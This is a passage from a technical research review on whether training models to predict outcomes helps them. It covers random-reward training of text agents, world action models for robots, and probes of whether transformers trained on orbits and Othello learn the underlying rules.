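A final experiment used VisualWebArena, where agents work on websites from screenshots. Coin-flip training raised the number of tasks solved at least once from 70 to 80 out of 201, and raised pass@1 from 11.48% to 12.66%. Che and colleagues didn't train an agent on true outcomes in this experiment, so the result shows only that random rewards can help on another kind of task.

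### What the training changed

All the trained agents wasted fewer steps. With the action list, the untrained agent spent 24.7% of its steps on ALFWorld repeating a cycle of the same actions and observations. That share fell to 3.3% for the agent trained on true outcomes, 2.1% for wrong outcomes and 1.9% for coin flips. The untrained agent also failed to carry out any action on 63% of its steps, compared with 14% to 20% for the trained agents. Because each task allows at most 30 steps, wasting fewer of them can help an agent a great deal even if it has learned nothing new about its environment.

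The trained agents also compared possible actions more often before choosing one. A language model labelled 300 steps from each agent and found such comparisons in 7.7% of the untrained agent's steps. The figure was 12.3% for the agent trained on true outcomes, 9.7% for wrong outcomes and 12.7% for coin flips. Each trained agent made comparisons in 6 to 15 more steps than the untrained agent. The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers checked 60 steps that the same model had labelled as changes of mind, they agreed with 40 of the labels.

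In one example, an agent trained on wrong outcomes had to heat an apple. It was holding the apple in front of an open microwave that contained an egg. The agent predicted that the microwave wouldn't work because the apple wasn't inside, considered the stove, and then tried the microwave anyway. This heated the apple, so the agent finished the task despite its false prediction.

Che and colleagues also compared the agents at 710 fixed points in ALFWorld tasks. The agent trained on true outcomes and the one trained on wrong outcomes made very different predictions about what would happen next. On average, the first agent's odds for the true observation over a wrong one were nearly 10,000 times higher than the second's. But after reasoning, these two agents and the coin-flip agent chose similar actions. All three differed more from the untrained agent than from each other.

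### Why random rewards can help

Researchers had already seen this effect in mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on a standard benchmark by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only incorrect answers raised it by 24.1.

This model reasoned in Python code in most of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training with false rewards increased the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, so correct rewards weren't needed to make the model use a helpful method more often.

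Shao and colleagues' later explanation is that GRPO favours habits the model already has. GRPO limits how far training on a batch of answers can change a word's probability, often to 20% of its starting value. A word with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, after which further rewards can't raise it but penalties can still lower it. A word at 90% has an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach, so rewards can keep raising it. Even random rewards can therefore make common words and habits more common.

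This explanation doesn't fit the agent experiment well. The limit matters only when a model updates its weights more than once on the same batch of answers, because no probability has changed before the first update. Che and colleagues' published settings specify a single update per batch.

Researchers also disagree about the mathematics results. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, lists two other explanations. One is that the model had seen the benchmark in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The other is that strong models from any family can improve under random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) finds that the limit on updates makes models more confident, but that greater confidence alone doesn't improve their answers. The review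 concludes that the question is still open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers an explanation that fits the agents better. A prompt can bring out useful behaviour, and some random updates then strengthen it. The researchers gave a model strings of random tokens and rewarded its responses at random. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The pattern was the same in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect isn't limited to one model family.

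The prompt in the audit told every agent to reason step by step about the effect of an action, so the coin-flip agent practised prediction as much as the others. The only difference was that the outcome didn't correct its predictions. Its improvement is evidence that this correction isn't essential, but attempting predictions may still be useful practice. Testing that would require another agent that received random rewards for something unrelated, such as mathematics problems.

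### Limits of the audit

All the text experiments in the audit used one model with 7 billion weights, from a family that responds unusually well to bad rewards. Shao and colleagues found that general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly even when trained on incorrect answers, while Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse under false rewards. An audit of a Llama agent might find that true outcomes matter much more.

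False rewards may also help less with new material. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards worked clearly better than other rewards on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. ALFWorld is several years older than Qwen2.5, so the agents may have been using something they had already learned about it.

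The audit also provides little evidence about new situations. Che and colleagues trained and tested each agent in the same environment. Their ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a total of 274 tasks, the number of familiar and unfamiliar test games combined, and they don't report the two kinds separately. They also didn't follow any of the false-outcome training with training on task rewards. Yu and colleagues' most relevant result on new situations is a 10.9-point gain in unfamiliar rooms, and we therefore don't know whether training on wrong outcomes would reproduce it.

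A control run by Yu and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained an agent on the same data for the same number of steps, but rewarded any prediction in the correct format, even if it was wrong. It completed 15.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 13.0% without training and 32.6% with the full method. They conclude that the full method's gain came from learning to predict the environment.

The two controls' results may be compatible. Once a model reliably uses the correct format, every answer in a group earns 1, so GRPO has almost no reward differences to learn from. With coin-flip rewards, all eight answers in a group get the same reward less than 1% of the time, so the weights keep changing. Yu and colleagues' control is good evidence that seeing the data and learning the format aren't enough, but it doesn't rule out a gain from continued reinforcement.

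### Evidence that accurate predictions matter

A study of Rubik's cubes gives better evidence that learning true outcomes can help. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch, so the training could not strengthen behaviour they had already learned. Some networks first learned to predict the colour of every square after a series of random moves. They then learned to copy the shortest solutions, and finally trained with GRPO on a reward for solving the cube.

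On the standard 3×3 cube, networks trained only to copy solutions solved 14.7% of test cubes before GRPO and 16.9% after it. Networks that had first learned to predict the colours solved 23.5% before and 27.9% after. Learning to predict therefore raised the share solved before GRPO and roughly doubled the gain from GRPO's rewards, from 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points.

The researchers then varied the amount of prediction training across 41 networks for each size of cube. They measured how accurately a simple program could read the colours from a network's internal activity, and compared this with the network's later gain from GRPO. The correlation was 0.80 for the 2×2 cube but only 0.35 for the 3×3 cube. Leaving out the networks with the least accurate representations raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. Gupta and colleagues left them out on the grounds that some were too weak to earn any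 rewards and others gained a lot only because they had started so low. But the higher correlations depend on a choice the researchers made after seeing the results.

Networks with better representations had also trained for longer, so the correlation can't separate the effects of the two. To control for this, another experiment split a fixed amount of data between predicting colours and copying solutions. With the longest training, the networks did best when about an eighth of the data went to prediction and worse when none did, so the benefit wasn't just a result of extra training.

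The researchers also replaced a network's internal record of the cube with one of a different cube. Networks that had practised prediction were more likely to choose a move that suited the substituted cube, so they were using the record to choose moves. But a Rubik's cube is an unusually favourable case for prediction training, because each move has one exact result and a solver needs to know that result to choose the next move. The test cubes were new examples of the same puzzle, so this study doesn't test out-of-distribution performance either.

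Gao and colleagues ran a control closer to the audit, using their method of judging actions by their predicted results. Their agent played 500 new ALFWorld games, proposing four actions at each step. They then trained it to prefer the action with the best predicted result, without any reward for completing tasks. Acting alone afterwards, it completed 65.3% of test games, up from 57.1%. When they instead trained it to prefer the action it had proposed most often, with the same data and number of updates, it completed 56.9%.

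In this case, extra training without information about consequences had no effect. One likely reason is that the agent had already trained on ALFWorld with task rewards, so it had less to gain from learning to write valid commands and avoid loops. If so, the improvements that the audit still found after training on false outcomes may be ones that any agent gets early in training, and the benefit of true outcomes may be easier to see later in training.

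The accuracy of the predictions also seemed to matter. When Gao and colleagues stopped updating the prediction model partway through training, the agent scored 76.3% on ALFWorld and 38.7% on ScienceWorld. Agents trained the same way but with updates throughout averaged 88.4% and 47.2%. They ran the version with halted updates only once in each environment, and all the experiments used one Qwen model with 4 billion weights.

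Gao and colleagues also trained the agent itself to predict outcomes, by adding the prediction loss from *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* to standard reinforcement learning. The success rate on ALFWorld was 85.4%, compared with an average of 63.5% without the added loss. On ScienceWorld, the success rate was lower with the added loss: 35.6% in the best of three settings, compared with 39.3% without it. They didn't repeat this test with false outcomes, so we can't tell how much of the ALFWorld gain depended on the outcomes being true.

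## Training robots to predict future video

Training robots to predict what their cameras will show next helps them on familiar tasks, but it doesn't reliably help them when conditions change. In the most careful comparison, two versions of one robot policy (the program that chooses the robot's movements) both learned to predict video and did almost equally well on familiar tasks. When conditions changed, the version that didn't use its predictions while acting did much worse than the other.

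### Two families of robot policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a model pretrained mainly on still images and text. Developers fine-tune it on recordings of people operating a robot. It learns to output the operator's next movements, given the current camera images and an instruction such as "put the cube in the bowl". This is imitation learning, and it usually doesn't require the model to predict what the movements will do.

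A world action model is a video-generating model trained further to predict both a robot's movements and the camera frames that follow them. The training recordings already contain those frames, so no extra labeling is needed. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) give the example of untying a shoelace. A vision-language-action model (VLA) may recognize a shoelace but still fail to untie it if no demonstration contained the necessary movements. They expect a model pretrained on web video to do better because it has already learned how objects move.

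The two targets share one loss:

total loss = action loss + λ × video loss

The number λ sets how much the video counts. Both parts usually rely on flow matching, which blends the correct answer y with random noise ε in proportions set by a number t between 0 and 1:

y_t = (1 − t)y + tε

loss = ‖f(y_t, t, o, l) − (ε − y)‖²

The model f receives the blend, the value of t, the current images o and the instruction l, and must output the noise minus the answer y. For the action loss, y is the operator's movements, and for the video loss, it is the real future frames in compressed form. Suppose one number in a future frame is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.5. The model receives 0.2 and should output −1.2. Subtracting half of −1.2 from 0.2 recovers the 0.8. To generate video at test time, the model starts from pure noise (t = 1) and removes it over several steps, often ten.

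This training only partly counts as predicting an outcome before seeing it. The input contains none of the real future at t = 1, but at t = 0.5 half of it is the real future, so the model is cleaning up an outcome already partly contained in its input.

### Comparing the families under altered conditions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, tested existing policies from both families on simulated tasks. LIBERO uses one robot arm, and RoboTwin 2.0 uses two. The altered version of LIBERO comes from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025). It changes the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of objects. Zhang and colleagues made similar changes to RoboTwin. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

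| Tasks | Policy | Family | Original conditions | Altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arm | π0.5 | VLA | 96.9 | 85.7 |
| One arm | X-VLA | VLA | 98.1 | 71.4 |
| One arm | Cosmos-Policy | World action model | 98.5 | 82.2 |
| One arm | GE-Act | World action model | 94.4 | 80.3 |
| Two arms | π0.5 | VLA | 78.4 | 58.6 |
| Two arms | X-VLA | VLA | 65.6 | 53.1 |
| Two arms | LingBot-VA | World action model | 92.1 | 74.2 |

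On the two-armed tasks, LingBot-VA led π0.5 by 15.6 points under altered conditions and by 13.7 points under the original ones, so little of its advantage was specific to new situations. On the one-armed tasks, π0.5 scored higher than any other policy in the study under altered conditions, although Cosmos-Policy did slightly better under the original ones. LingBot-VA also loses its lead on LIBERO-Plus, where it scored 69.5% according to *Faster-WAM* (2026).

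LingBot-VA completed between 81% and 91% of the two-armed tasks after changes to the wording, lighting, background, noise or layout, but only 28.9% with the camera moved and 36.2% with a different starting pose. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining on video helps less when the geometry of the scene changes.

These results can't isolate the effect of predicting video, because the policies differ in many other ways. LingBot-VA trained on about 16,000 hours of robot recordings before it trained on the test tasks, while Cosmos-Policy had no such general robot training. π0.5 trained on data from several kinds of robot and many settings, as well as web images with captions and questions. The world action models that Zhang and colleagues list range from 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The software implementation can also affect scores. An earlier VLA, π0, has a published score of 53.6% on LIBERO-Plus,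 but it scored 69.4% when Zhang and colleagues ran a different implementation.

Differences in robot pretraining make it especially hard to compare world action models with VLAs. In controlled experiments, *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that pretraining on robot recordings and first-person human video mainly improved performance in conditions that later training didn't cover. A policy with more of this pretraining could therefore look more robust whether it was a world action model or a VLA. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that world action models often disturb irrelevant objects less than VLAs do and have more internal features related to the future. The paper describes this evidence as associative, so it doesn't show that predicting the future caused the better behaviour.

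### DreamZero and the value of more video

Ye and colleagues controlled for more of these differences. They trained DreamZero, a world action model with 14 billion weights, on about 500 hours of recordings of a two-armed robot in 22 environments, and trained VLAs on the same recordings with the same batch size and number of steps. They then tested every policy in new places with new objects, giving partial credit for unfinished tasks.

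DreamZero averaged 62.2% on the kinds of task that appeared in training, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA. On unseen tasks, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5%, compared with 16.3%. These VLAs had already been trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. VLAs without that training scored close to zero on both kinds of task.

Model size doesn't explain the gap either. In a smaller experiment on easy pick-and-place tasks, DreamZero scored 21% with 5 billion weights and 50% with 14 billion, while VLAs of both sizes scored zero. But a policy that scores zero in a new place may never have learned the task. Ye and colleagues don't report scores from places that appeared in training, so we can't tell how much of DreamZero's lead was specific to new places. DreamZero also started from a model pretrained on web video, which could account for much of the lead.

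Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating prediction. They trained DreamZero further on videos of nine unseen tasks, with no record of the movements involved, so it could learn from them only through the video loss. The average score on these tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with 12 minutes of video of people, and to 55.4% with 20 minutes of video of another robot. However, the standard errors are about 8 to 10 points, and they did not test the same amount of extra training without the new videos.

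*ZimaBlue* (2026), from Joy Future Academy, reports a similar benefit on a much larger scale. A world action model trained on 300 hours of data from one robot succeeded in 36.1% of attempts at tasks it hadn't been trained on. Adding data from other robots, for a total of 6,000 hours, raised this to 46.1%. Pretraining on video as well, for a total of more than 120,000 hours, raised it to 77.8%. Video prediction lets the model learn from all this footage, most of which has no record of movements. But the experiment varies the amount of data, so it doesn't show that predicting is a better way to learn from a given recording.

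### Does prediction matter only during training?

Generating video is slow, so researchers want to know whether a policy needs to predict the future each time it acts. Predicting video only during training might be enough, because it could improve how the policy represents what it sees. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fast-WAM* that the main benefit comes from predicting video during training.

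Their policy has a video part with 5 billion weights and an action part with 1 billion. The video part learns to predict future frames. The action part can use the video part's processing of the current frame, but Yuan and colleagues block it from the future frames so that information about the future can't leak into its choice of movements. At test time, they remove the future frames altogether. They compared this design with three alternatives, again measured by the percentage of tasks completed:

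| Policy | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM: predicts video only in training | 97.6 | 91.8 |
| Joint version: generates video and movements together | 98.5 | 90.6 |
| Video-first version: generates video, then movements | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| No video prediction in training | 93.5 | 83.8 |

The policy in the last row has the same design and pretrained weights as Fast-WAM and lacks only the video loss, so it is a much better control than a VLA. Learning to predict video on the robot's own recordings added 4.1 points on LIBERO and 8.0 on RoboTwin. On a real towel-folding task, the policy without the video loss succeeded 10% of the time, far less often than the others. Generating future video at test time made little difference to success on either benchmark, and it slowed the robot's decisions. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to choose its movements, while the video-first version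 took 810.

Both benchmarks test familiar conditions. Half of the RoboTwin tests use randomized scenes, but so did 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about familiar tasks but little about new situations.

### The same comparison in new situations

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested Fast-WAM and the joint version in situations that differed from training in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*. Both started from the same pretrained video model, trained on the same robot data for the same amount of time, and learned to predict video. The only difference was that the action part of the joint version could read from the future frames, so at test time its policy generated future frames alongside its movements.

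| Test | Joint version (%) | Fast-WAM (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75 | 96.85 | 0.90 |
| Altered conditions | 67.72 | 53.75 | 13.97 |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 | 8.45 |
| Unseen tasks | 6.25 | 2.10 | 4.15 |
| Unseen tasks, with action-free video | 69.90 | 5.90 | 64.00 |

The altered conditions come from LIBERO-Plus, and the test involved no retraining. For the third test, Zhou and colleagues used ten training demonstrations per task instead of the usual 40 to 50. For the unseen tasks, they trained on three of LIBERO's four task groups and tested on the fourth, repeating this for each group. In the last test, they also trained the video part on videos of the left-out tasks, without any record of the robot's movements.

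These differences barely showed on the familiar tasks. Anyone who tested the two versions only on LIBERO would reasonably have chosen Fast-WAM, which is faster and succeeds almost as often there.

In the last and most informative test, both versions practised predicting video of the left-out tasks. This raised the joint version's success rate by 63.65 points and Fast-WAM's by only 3.80. Fast-WAM's action part evidently couldn't use what its video part had learned about how these tasks unfold.

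In that test, the tasks were new to the action part but not to the video part. Without the extra videos, the tasks were new to both parts, and both versions almost always failed. The joint version's small lead was inconsistent. On the tasks that test handling different objects, Fast-WAM succeeded 8.4% of the time and the joint version 1.6%.

The pattern also appeared on a real two-armed robot, scored by the share of each task's sub-goals it completed. On familiar tasks, Fast-WAM scored 87.6% and the joint version 87.0%. With different lighting, backgrounds or layouts, Fast-WAM fell to 25.2% and the joint version to 68.3%. On an unseen task with action-free video, Fast-WAM scored 10.0% and the joint version 68.9%.

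These results are consistent with Yuan and colleagues' measurements, but their conclusion that prediction matters mainly during training holds only when the robot's task and surroundings stay familiar. When conditions changed, predictive training alone did not make Fast-WAM robust. The text agents that learned to predict their environments used the same weights for predictions and actions, which may be why they improved in unfamiliar rooms without making predictions as they acted.

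Neither group tested a policy trained without the video loss under altered conditions, so we don't know how much predictive training contributed to Fast-WAM's score of 53.75%. Zhou and colleagues also tested two VLAs on LIBERO-Plus. VLA-Adapter, which had no large-scale robot pretraining, scored 59.0%, and π0.5, which had a great deal, scored 84.4%. The comparison is rough because the policies have different designs, but both VLAs were more robust than Fast-WAM even though neither learned to predict video.

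### Why an unfinished prediction is enough

The joint version normally turns noise into future frames over ten steps, each requiring a pass through the video part. Zhou and colleagues tried stopping after the first pass, without retraining the policy. The input to that pass has pure noise in place of the future frames.

On one group of LIBERO tasks, this single pass beat Fast-WAM by 26.4 points under altered conditions, 8.2 with ten demonstrations, 13.4 on unseen tasks and 89.8 on unseen tasks with video. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points to any of these scores and slightly lowered the score under altered conditions, so the benefit doesn't come from having a finished forecast.

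Pure noise contains no information about the future, so to begin turning it into video, the network must use the current image and the instruction to estimate what is likely to happen. The action part uses the internal activity that produces this estimate, so it doesn't need the finished frames.

In the first pass, at t = 1, the input is just ε. Training pushes the model toward the output with the smallest expected squared error, which is ε minus the average of y, given the current image and instruction. Subtracting that output from ε leaves the average. A single pass can therefore give only an average of the possible futures, as Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) point out in *iWAM*.

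When Zhou and colleagues replaced the noise with zeros and trained the policy to work with those instead, success on unseen tasks with video fell from 97.2% to 9.8%, and success under altered conditions fell from 87.5% to 65.3%. They suggest that noise works because the video model learned to process it during pretraining.

Zhou and colleagues used these findings to build Simple-WAM, which makes one pass over pure noise at test time. It also trains on pure noise in half of its examples, which the ordinary method rarely does. Simple-WAM scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus and took 75 milliseconds to choose its movements, compared with 67.7% and 287 milliseconds for the joint version. They suggest that a strange-looking scene corrupts generated frames but can't corrupt pure noise, because noise has no content to corrupt.

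Varying the share of pure noise also gives a rough test of whether hiding the outcome helps. Zhou and colleagues averaged success rates under altered conditions, with ten demonstrations, and on unseen tasks with video. The average was 90.8% when training rarely used pure noise, 94.2% when half of the examples did, and 88.6% when all of them did. The policy trained only on pure noise, whose video part never saw any trace of the future in its input, did worst. They attribute this to the mismatch with pretraining, so the result is weak evidence against hiding the outcome, but it doesn't support the idea that hiding it completely is best.

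### When many futures are possible

Kapoor and colleagues trained policies, including Fast-WAM, on DROID, a more varied collection of 95,000 recordings from 564 real scenes, and tested them in environments absent from it. In simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded 9.2% of the time, compared with 96.7% for a policy that generated the future first. On a real robot, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. These gaps are much larger than those in Zhou and colleagues' test of altered conditions. But Kapoor and colleagues don't report results from familiar DROID scenes, so Fast-WAM may have learned poorly from DROID in general.

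The gap was much smaller on LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO. The policy that generated future video led by an average of 7.1 points when the video and action parts were trained together, and by 3.1 when they were trained separately.

The pure-noise method worked in only one of these settings. On LIBERO-PRO, a policy that trained and acted on a single pass from random noise did about as well as one that generated the future. After training on DROID, the pure-noise method succeeded less than 3% of the time in simulated tests. Kapoor and colleagues found that futures generated from random noise differed from the demonstrated ones more than ten times as much on DROID as on LIBERO. When possible futures vary this much, their average can be useless. For example, if a gripper could pass to the left or right of a bottle, the average path would hit the bottle.

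When the video model generated a complete future from random noise during training, the video might show the gripper going left while the demonstration went right. To avoid this, Kapoor and colleagues ran the video model backwards from the real future frames to find the noise that would produce them. The action part then learned from a single pass over that noise. At test time, the real future wasn't available, so the policy used random noise. It succeeded 93.3% of the time in simulation, and a faster variant succeeded 85.0% of the time on the real robot.

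In this method, the noise used in training carries information about what really happened. The video part learns to predict, but the action part learns which movements bring about a future that has already occurred, which is closer to hindsight training. The joint version in Zhou and colleagues' study is similar, because its action part trains on real future frames mixed with varying amounts of noise. Yuan and colleagues treated this information as leakage and blocked it, and their policy was the less robust one. Letting a robot's action part see the outcome in training may be useful as long as the video part can supply a predicted outcome at test time.

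Both studies used the same video model with 5 billion weights. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether a larger model, or one with extensive robot pretraining, would still need a predicted future when it acts.

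## Accurate prediction without the underlying rule: planets, board games and video

A model can predict familiar data accurately either by learning the true rule or by relying on a shortcut. To tell which, researchers use simulated planets, board games and videos of simple objects, where they know the rule and can check whether the model has learned it. Many of these models predicted almost perfectly without learning the rule in a form that carried over to new problems. But the same kind of training, with different inputs and data, produced a model that computes gravitational forces.

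### Orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler discovered in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that applies to much more than planets. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained to make Kepler's kind of prediction would also learn Newton's law.

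Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) with 109 million weights to predict each position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (an R² above 0.9999). Compared with a baseline that assumed the planets stayed still, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

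Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at a distance r:

F = G × m₁m₂ ÷ r²

G is a constant, and the force falls to a quarter if the distance doubles. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to output the force on each planet in our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points in each orbit. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, so the model didn't need to know any masses. Its predictions for the remaining points were still poor. A simple method that averaged the forces from the two most similar examples did well with the same examples when it received the true positions, velocities and masses, so the examples contained enough information to predict the remaining forces.

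The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no model could work out the unscaled force from positions alone. To deal with this, the training data included the true force at two points in each test system. The masses stay constant, so the model only had to work out how the force changes with distance. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions in each of five samples:

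| Sample | Best-fitting formula for the force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ ÷ r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 ÷ sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) ÷ (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 ÷ m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The formula for sample 2 gives about 0.54 for every planet, because they all have less than a thousandth of the Sun's mass and the formula barely varies for masses that small. Given the predictions of the simple averaging method, the program found Newton's law in all five samples.

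Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. That conclusion may be stronger than the formulas support. The researchers call the samples galaxies, but each is 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, and the search program returns a formula even when no simple one fits. The five unrelated formulas are good evidence that the model's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that it learned five other laws.

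The result was similar when the researchers trained another model on pairs of objects with comparable masses, whose motion reveals more about those masses. The best formula, m₁ ÷ e^r, was still wrong, though it correctly has the force weaken with distance. The researchers also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in an orbit and the force at 10 of 450 points, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the models' training text surely included Newton's law many times.

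### The inductive bias probe

A few examples can fit many rules. The kind of rule a learner tends to settle on is called its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues measure this with a test they call an inductive bias probe. They reason that a model that has learned how a system works should use the system's true state when it learns a new task from a few examples.

Suppose a walker moves along a line with five positions, starting at position 1. At each step it moves right (R), moves left (L) or stays put. A model has learned to predict the next move in such sequences. Consider three of them:

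| Moves | Final position | Number of right moves |
|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 |
| R, L, R | 2 | 2 |
| R, R | 3 | 2 |

The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences, and record its answers for sequences it hasn't seen. They do this 100 times, each time starting from the original model with new random labels.

A model that tracks position will give "R" and "R, L, R" the same answer every time, because both end at position 2. It will give "R, R" a different answer about half the time, because position 3 has its own random label. A model that only counts right moves will give "R, L, R" and "R, R" the same answer every time. Because positions 2 and 3 often share a label by chance, one set of labels can't reliably distinguish the two models, but the pattern over 100 sets can.

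The probe produces two scores. The same-state score measures how often the model gives matching answers to sequences that end in the same state, and the different-state score measures how often it gives different answers to sequences that end in different states. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed because a model that gives every sequence the same answer gets a perfect same-state score.

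Planets don't have a short list of possible states, so the researchers used numerical labels calculated from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then checked whether the model gave similar answers for similar states. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Board games and the limits of the probe

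Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the five-position line and to Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing tiles on an 8×8 board. They trained five types of network to predict the next move from the moves so far, using 20 million games for Othello. Each network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time. The table compares networks that started from random weights with networks that had already learned to predict moves:

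| Network | Line, same-state | Line, different-state | Othello, same-state | Othello, different-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

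On the line, learning to predict moves raised nine of the ten scores. In Othello, it raised the same-state score for every network except the transformer, so those four got better at recognising that different sequences of moves had led to the same board. But it lowered the different-state score for all five networks, which means they became more likely to treat different boards as the same.

The networks seem to group boards by which moves are legal next. Two Othello boards can have different tiles but the same legal moves, and a model trained only to predict the next move loses little by treating them alike. For the transformer, the different-state score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. The other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, its boards often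 had some wrong tiles but exactly the right legal moves.

A shortcut like this could still be useful for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned each network to answer three new questions about the board: which colour has more tiles, whether black has more tiles in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more tiles along the edges. All five networks did better on all three questions if they had first learned to predict moves. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first question and from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second. This is clear evidence that learning to predict moves helped with different tasks in the same game, although the comparison is with networks that had no earlier training.

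The transformer improved this much even though neither of its Othello probe scores had risen. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also did better on the new questions, but they give only the size of each correlation, not its direction. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the same sizes, but the direction is opposite to the one they report. Across the ten trained and untrained networks, a higher combined score (the same-state score divided by 1 minus the different-state score) went with lower accuracy. The Othello probe also covers only 210 ten-move openings, each a different ordering of the same ten moves. A low score shows that a model doesn't readily use the full board after seeing 100 examples, but it's a poor guide to how much the earlier training will help with a new task.

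### Whether fine-tuning hides what a model has learned

The probe and the force tests both change the model's weights before measuring anything. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this can destroy the knowledge researchers want to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained model's weights fixed and trained only a linear probe, which estimates the force as a weighted sum of numbers from the model's internal activity.

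On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. A similar probe applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the model had already carried out much of the force calculation. After full fine-tuning on forces, the correlation fell to 0.05. The fine-tuned model had lost information about the planets' speed and distance from the star, but not about mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

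That criticism applies to the test on our solar system, where all the planets orbit the same star. It applies less well to the larger test, because Vafa and colleagues varied the mass of the star across those 9,000 systems and the model still failed.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulated supernova that none of the networks predicted well, linear probes found almost no information about the energy of the gas, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the network learned to estimate the energy during fine-tuning.

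The orbit model therefore seems to contain more physics than its fine-tuned predictions suggest, but not an exact law. The linear probe's estimates were off by about 25% on average, and the best formula for them combined 1/r² with another term that shouldn't be there. Vafa and colleagues also rightly point out that linear probes can find information in a model that the model doesn't use. If a few thousand fine-tuning steps erase the model's information about distance, that information is of little help when fine-tuning it for a new task.

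### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit model failed and then trained transformers that did form an accurate representation of force. They identified three problems. The first was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The tokens for neighbouring bins start out unrelated, so the model has to learn from the data which positions are close together.

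The original model learned only roughly where the bins lie in space. When Liu and colleagues examined its representations of the bins, a linear probe could account for only about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. A circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. Without accurate positions for two objects, a model can't accurately calculate the distance between them, which it needs for the force. Using more bins makes the problem worse. In a simpler one-dimensional test, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

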